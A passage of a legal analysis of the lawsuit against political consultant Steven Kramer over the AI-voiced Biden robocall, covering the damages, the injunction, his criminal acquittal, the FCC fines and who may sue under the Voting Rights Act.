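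That makes $2,500. If a defendant acted willfully or knowingly, the TCPA allows a court to double or triple the amount, and the state laws require it to do one or the other. Saint-Marc tripled all three sums, relying mainly on the FCC's finding that Kramer had knowingly used false caller ID to mislead voters and had "acted without remorse". This brought the total to $7,500 for each voter, or $22,500 altogether, plus interest from the date of judgment.

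The League received no damages, and the award includes neither the punitive damages nor the legal fees that the plaintiffs had sought. The total is small mainly because only three recipients sued. The FCC counted 9,581 calls, which at $7,500 each would come to almost $72 million, though some probably went unanswered and not every recipient could have proved the same violations.

### What the injunction forbids

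The plaintiffs also wanted a permanent injunction that began by ordering Kramer not to violate Section 11(b), the TCPA's robocall provision or the New Hampshire robocall laws. Lawyers call this an "obey the law" injunction. Saint-Marc had criticised the same approach in 2024, when the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, and she rejected it again.

Part of Saint-Marc's objection was that such a general order is too vague to enforce fairly through contempt. The plaintiffs relied on *S.E.C. v. McLellan*, a 2024 securities fraud case in which a Massachusetts federal court ordered a defendant to comply with certain laws. But that defendant, unlike Kramer, had agreed to the order as part of a settlement. The judge was still uneasy about it, and the final version specified the prohibited conduct. Saint-Marc also pointed to the wording of the TCPA, which lets a private plaintiff sue to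 stop "such violation". She took this to mean the violation that led to the lawsuit, not every possible breach of the statute.

She wrote a replacement, which McAuliffe adopted. It permanently bans Kramer, anywhere in the United States, from:

- organising a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign that intimidates, threatens or coerces registered voters, or tries to, so as to make them afraid or reluctant to vote;
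- using an automated dialling system, or hiring someone to use one, for election calls with a recording convincingly altered to put words in someone's mouth without that person's consent;
- causing caller ID to display misleading or inaccurate information on election calls;
- sending a prerecorded political message that does not disclose, within 30 seconds, whom it is for and who is paying;
- knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a call that supports or opposes a candidate, party or ballot measure, or that contains information about a candidate or party.

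The ban on altered recordings targets deepfakes most directly, but it may not cover all deepfake robocalls. It uses the TCPA's definition of an automated dialling system, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). The equipment must be able to use a random or sequential number generator, and dialling from a stored list is not enough. Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting a list of Democratic voters, so depending on the equipment, he could argue that this ban would not cover a second campaign run the same way. The bans on false caller ID, undisclosed sponsors and misrepresented origins have no such limit, so a repeat of the January 2024 call would still violate the injunction.

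Those last two bans closely follow the text of the New Hampshire robocall laws, so they are close to an order to obey the law. But they limit Kramer's risk of contempt to political calls. They also require him to follow New Hampshire's rules in all 50 states.

Saint-Marc gave the order national reach because, although Kramer had targeted New Hampshire, an order limited to that state would not fully protect the national League, which works throughout the country. She cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit but allowed judges to give plaintiffs complete relief. The League's standing, which McAuliffe had found a close question, was therefore important to the order's scope, since three New Hampshire voters suing alone would have had a much weaker case for restricting Kramer's conduct in other states.

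### Why the court granted an injunction this time

McAuliffe had denied the preliminary injunction only eight months earlier, for two reasons. The more specific wording dealt with one of them. The other was that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm was likely, and the change on that point is harder to explain.

In her 2024 recommendation for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Saint-Marc thought Kramer was unlikely to try again while he faced an indictment and a proposed fine. By October 2025, the jury had acquitted him and the FCC had imposed the fine. She now wrote that he was likely to continue "given his attitude", relying on the plaintiffs' arguments about his conduct. She did not give the acquittal as a reason, although it had removed one restraint on him. The FCC's finding that he had shown no remorse, issued after her first recommendation, supports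 her view.

Kramer's default probably mattered at least as much. In 2024 the plaintiffs had to make a clear showing against three companies that disputed their case, but in 2025 Saint-Marc took their allegations as true, and nobody argued that Kramer had learned his lesson. She also found that more of Kramer's calls would interfere with the three voters' rights, and did not revisit her earlier point that they could recognise a fake. That point is a fair objection to this part of the injunction, but it has less force against the League, which would have to spend time correcting a false message whether or not its own members believed it.

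### Kramer's refusal to pay

On 25 November 2025 Kramer said he would not pay the voters. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email, according to the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*. He also called the lawsuit a publicity stunt. His explanation doesn't fit the dates, because the clerk entered the default in August 2024, more than nine months before the jury acquitted him.

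Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People told the Associated Press that the plaintiffs would explore further action if Kramer did not pay. Plaintiffs usually collect unpaid damages by asking a court to seize property or bank funds, because refusing to pay is not normally contempt. Kramer's lawyer had described Louisiana as Kramer's main home, so the plaintiffs would probably have to register the judgment there first and then find something worth seizing. The legal work could easily cost a large part of the $22,500 they recovered. The court that issued the injunction, however, can punish a violation of it directly.

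As of 27 November 2026, the latest document on Free Speech For People's case page was the default judgment from a year earlier. The page listed no appeal, collection proceeding or contempt motion, and showed no sign that Kramer had paid. This is not conclusive, because the page contains a selection of documents rather than the court's full docket. The League of Women Voters' timeline in June 2026 and Democracy Docket's summary in July both ended with the consent judgment of May 2025 and left out the judgment against Kramer.

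## The civil suit beside the prosecution and the fines, and who else could bring one

The prosecution, the FCC's penalties and the League's lawsuit all concerned the same evening of calls but ended very differently. In June 2025, after a jury acquitted Kramer of crimes over the robocall, he said he would not pay the FCC's $6 million fine, Ramer (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

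| Who acted | Standard of proof | Result | Money ordered and paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire prosecutors, against Kramer | Beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal on all 22 counts, June 2025 | None |
| FCC, against Kramer | The agency's own findings; a jury decides only if the government sues to collect | Fine, September 2024 | $6 million ordered; Kramer said he would not pay |
| FCC, against Lingo | Not tested, because Lingo settled | Settlement, August 2024 | $1 million agreed; payment unconfirmed |
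| The League and three voters, against Kramer | More likely than not, but his default conceded the facts | Default judgment, November 2025 | $22,500 ordered; Kramer said he would not pay |
| The League and three voters, against the companies | Not tested, because the companies settled | Settlements, spring 2025 | None in the consent judgment; Lingo's terms are not public |

Lingo is the most likely to have paid, because it had the most to lose by refusing. In February 2024 the FCC told all voice providers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with its illegal robocalls within 48 hours. A phone company could hardly survive that. The FCC later proposed a $2 million fine and settled for $1 million. It had no comparable way to put pressure on Kramer, a consultant who could hire somebody else to place his calls.

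### The criminal trial

The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced that Kramer had been indicted for voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanor. He originally faced 26 charges, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) puts the number at 22 by the time of his trial in Belknap County, half of them felonies. Kramer faced up to seven years in prison on each felony count and a year in jail on each misdemeanor.

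He repeated in court that he had made the call as a warning about AI. He testified that he kept hearing from people using AI in campaigns and had made a New Year's resolution to do something about the lack of regulation. He recalled thinking that this would be his "one good deed this year."

Kramer's defence also argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, so the voter suppression law did not apply. It further argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. The straw-poll argument looks weaker in hindsight, because the committee later dropped its threat not to seat the state's delegates. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them.

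Neither would have helped Kramer much in the League's case. The Voting Rights Act covers primaries, and Biden's status did not matter under RSA 664:14-b because the script also named Donald Trump. The TCPA claim did not require an election.

The acquittal did not protect him from the civil suit either. A jury acquits when prosecutors fail to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is different from finding that the defendant did nothing wrong. A civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so evidence that falls short of the criminal standard can still meet the civil one. Saint-Marc's recommendation for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted an appeals court's view that an acquittal is generally not admissible in a civil case about the same incident. The League and the voters were also not parties to the prosecution, so its outcome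 could not bind them.

### A fine that Kramer does not yet owe

The FCC fined Kramer for spoofing the caller ID, not for cloning Biden's voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids transmitting misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value. The FCC could therefore treat "save your vote" as a lie about voting, without having to show that it was a threat.

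The spoofing ban fits what Kramer did better than Section 11(b) does, but the voters could not sue under it. The TCPA lets private parties sue over violations of its subsection on automated and prerecorded calls, and the spoofing ban is in a different subsection.

The FCC set the amount by verifying 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, charging $1,000 for each verified call, and doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer emailed to confirm that he had received the proposed fine, but he never contested it.

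That silence may not have hurt him yet. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. AT&T*, in which AT&T and Verizon challenged fines over their customers' location data. Two years earlier, the Court had barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The companies argued that the FCC was likewise denying them a jury, but the justices upheld its procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains.

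The FCC won 8–1, but only because its orders do not themselves require anyone to pay. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that they merely state the agency's views and do not settle the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that a duty to pay arises only after a later trial in which a jury considers the case afresh.

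Kramer's fine therefore survives, but he does not have to pay unless the Justice Department sues him and wins. It is unclear whether the department has sued. The $22,500 is much smaller, but he owes it now because it is a court judgment. The ruling also leaves people who ignore FCC fines better off than those who pay them. AT&T and Verizon had paid theirs, and the Court declined to address their argument that they were entitled to a refund because the orders had misled them into paying. Justice Thomas objected in his dissent that the companies were being punished for obeying an order they believed was binding.

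The case of Scott Rhodes shows how long collection can take. In January 2021 the FCC fined him about $9.9 million for thousands of spoofed robocalls. The Justice Department sued him in Montana later that year and won a judgment in October 2023, 33 months after the fine. At that pace, a judgment against Kramer would come in about June 2027, and the government would still have to collect the money. The government generally has five years to sue for a penalty, and on the strictest count that period would end in January 2029.

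A collection trial would also put Kramer before a second jury. The government would have an easier standard to meet than the prosecutors did, but it would have to prove that he intended to defraud or cause harm. He could again testify that he meant the call as a warning.

### Whether private people can enforce Section 11(b)

The TCPA and the New Hampshire robocall laws expressly let injured people sue, but Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act does not. The Act authorises the Attorney General to enforce that section, and the League's right to do so had to be inferred from the rest of the Act. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), courts have drawn that inference only if Congress intended to give particular people both a right and a private way to enforce it.

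Lingo argued that Congress had left enforcement of Section 11(b) to the Attorney General alone. In July 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice sided with the plaintiffs in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024). It argued that Section 11(b) protects identifiable people, since it forbids intimidating "any person for voting or attempting to vote". Lingo did not dispute this, but the Coolidge Reagan Foundation did. Because the sentence begins "No person", the Foundation read it as a restriction on wrongdoers that gives voters no right of their own.

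The Foundation's best evidence came from elsewhere in the Act. Congress made it a crime to interfere with rights "secured by" a list of sections. The list includes Section 11(a), which concerns officials who refuse to let people vote or to count their votes, but omits 11(b). The omission looks deliberate, because Congress listed the whole of Section 11 when it described what the Attorney General could enforce.

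On the second requirement, the Justice Department pointed to parts of the Act that assume private lawsuits. One provides remedies when "an aggrieved person" sues to enforce the voting guarantees of the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments, and another lets a winning party other than the government recover legal fees in those suits. Lingo and the Foundation answered that this suit did not enforce those guarantees. Lingo said Section 11(b) rested on Congress's separate power over federal elections. The department replied that this could not be right, because the section also covers state and local elections. The Foundation's version of the argument was stronger. It said that the Fifteenth Amendment restrains governments and concerns race, while the robocall came from a private consultant and did not mention race.

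Precedent partly favours the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court allowed private suits under Section 5 of the Act in 1969, and under Section 10 in 1996. In the 1969 case it noted that the Attorney General had a limited staff and might not uncover violations quickly. That is also a practical reason to let voters sue over a call made two days before an election. But courts inferred such rights freely in 1969, and the Court rejected that approach in *Sandoval*. The present Court would probably find the Foundation's reading of the text more persuasive than the department's account of what Congress expected in 1965.

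Most trial courts have nevertheless sided with the plaintiffs. The department cited rulings from Colorado, Michigan, New York and Washington, D.C. Federal judges in Virginia in 2022, Georgia in 2023 and Alabama in 2025 ruled against the plaintiffs, although another judge in the same Georgia district declined to follow the 2023 decision. Saint-Marc's ruling supports neither side because she only assumed that the League could sue.

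That October, the department repeated its position in another *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), filed in an Alabama case. It said voters could also sue under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. That law would not normally help against someone like Kramer, who held no public office, so it is harder for voters to sue a private deepfaker than a state official who intimidates them.

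### The Supreme Court's detour in 2026

The most serious threat to private enforcement has come from the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. According to the National Constitution Center's *The next major challenge to the Voting Rights Act*, the court ruled in 2023 that only the Attorney General can enforce Section 2, the Act's main ban on racial discrimination in voting, and relied on that decision in another case in 2025. That year it also held that private parties cannot enforce Section 208, which lets voters who have a disability or cannot read choose someone to help them vote.

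The Section 208 ruling bears most directly on deepfakes. The appeals court read Section 208 together with Sections 11 and 12 and concluded, in a passage Saint-Marc quoted, that Congress wanted the Attorney General, "rather than private parties", to handle enforcement. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place in June 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). The ruling applies in Arkansas, Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska and the Dakotas. It does not decide whether private parties there can sue under Section 11(b), but a Minneapolis voter who received Kramer's call would probably lose such a claim.

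The Supreme Court had a chance to settle who may sue under Section 2 but did not. On 18 May 2026 it sent cases from Mississippi and North Dakota back for reconsideration in light of *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April decision that had weakened Section 2 itself, according to OPB's *The Supreme Court avoids taking up a fight over Voting Rights Act* (2026). Justice Jackson dissented in the North Dakota case, noting that *Callais* had not addressed who may sue and saying she would have reversed the Eighth Circuit outright, according to the docket entry for the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-253*.

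The Native American Rights Fund reported that the tribes and voters who brought that case asked in August to add constitutional claims. If the court allows them, the case could end without a ruling on private enforcement.

A ruling on Section 11(b) could come sooner from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Fair Fight, a voting rights group, sued the conservative group True the Vote for challenging the eligibility of about 364,000 Georgia voters before the Senate runoffs of January 2021. Fair Fight lost at trial in January 2024. The appeals judges seemed open to reversing that decision at a later hearing, according to Democracy Docket's *Appeals Court Could Crack Down on Anti-Voting Group's Dangerous Mass Voter Challenges*. Democracy Docket's *Georgia Voter Intimidation Challenge* lists the appeal as ongoing.

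Even if courts barred private plaintiffs from suing under Section 11(b), the three voters in the League's case would still have won their damages and most of the injunction. The League would have lost more, because it had not received a call and its standing under the state laws was uncertain. People targeted by a threatening deepfake in an online video would lose the most, because they could not sue under telephone law instead.

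### Suing the platform after *McLaughlin*

The telephone claims have become less predictable too, at least against companies. McAuliffe relied on the FCC's definition of "initiate" when he let the TCPA claim against Voice Broadcasting and Life proceed. Three months later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in TCPA cases must interpret the Act themselves, giving the FCC's reading appropriate respect but not treating it as binding. The case was about faxed advertisements, but the principle also covers robocalls.

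A calling platform could now argue that "initiate" means only placing the call, and that the FCC had no authority to extend it to companies that are closely involved. A judge might still agree with the FCC, or reach the same result through ordinary agency law, as Saint-Marc did when she held Kramer liable for calls that others had dialled. That reasoning works well against a client who orders the calls, but it is harder to use against a platform that carries out those orders.

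*McLaughlin* matters less for the cloned voice. Judges no longer have to accept the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI-generated voices, but the Act covers Kramer's call anyway because it was also a recording.

### Deepfakes that this lawsuit would not reach

McAuliffe's March 2025 order, which the companies had contested, would help anyone bringing a similar lawsuit more than the unopposed judgment against Kramer would, though neither ruling binds another judge.

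A plaintiff also has to know whom to sue. Investigators traced the call to Kramer, although he had told Carpenter that nobody could because he had spoofed the number. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo, Lingo identified Life, and by 7 February 2024 Life had named Kramer in its answer to an FCC subpoena. That was 17 days after the call and more than two weeks before NBC News published his name. Private plaintiffs generally cannot issue subpoenas until they have sued somebody, and someone who used a foreign provider, or posted a video from an anonymous account, would be much harder to find.

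New Hampshire legislators passed House Bill 1432 in 2024. The law, which took effect in January 2025, lets people sue over a deepfake of themselves made to embarrass, defame or otherwise harm them. If it had applied to the robocall, Biden would have been the natural plaintiff, and Kramer could have argued that he was trying to influence voters, not to damage Biden's reputation. The law gives no claim to voters who receive such a call. A 2024 California law did let people who received a deceptive election deepfake sue, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

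Section 11(b) has the opposite gap, because it protects voters but not the person imitated. It can cover some lies about voting. The U.S. Department of Justice cited a 1992 case over postcards that gave voters a false residency requirement, although that case is weak precedent because it ended in an agreed order. A deepfake that makes a candidate look bad is different, because it gives nobody a reason to fear voting.

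An advertisement from the 2026 Senate race in Georgia shows the difference. In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking the seat, released a video in which an AI-generated likeness of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff, gave a speech the senator had never made. The fake Ossoff said he had voted to keep the government shut down and had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. The video did not warn of any consequence for voting, so even McAuliffe's broad reading of "threat" would not cover it. Because the campaign published it online, the TCPA and robocall laws like New Hampshire's would not apply either.

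Ossoff could sue for defamation, but as a public figure he would have to prove that the campaign knew it was conveying something false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The campaign could answer that viewers would recognise the farm joke as satire. Voters who believed the video would have no claim under any of the four laws the League used.
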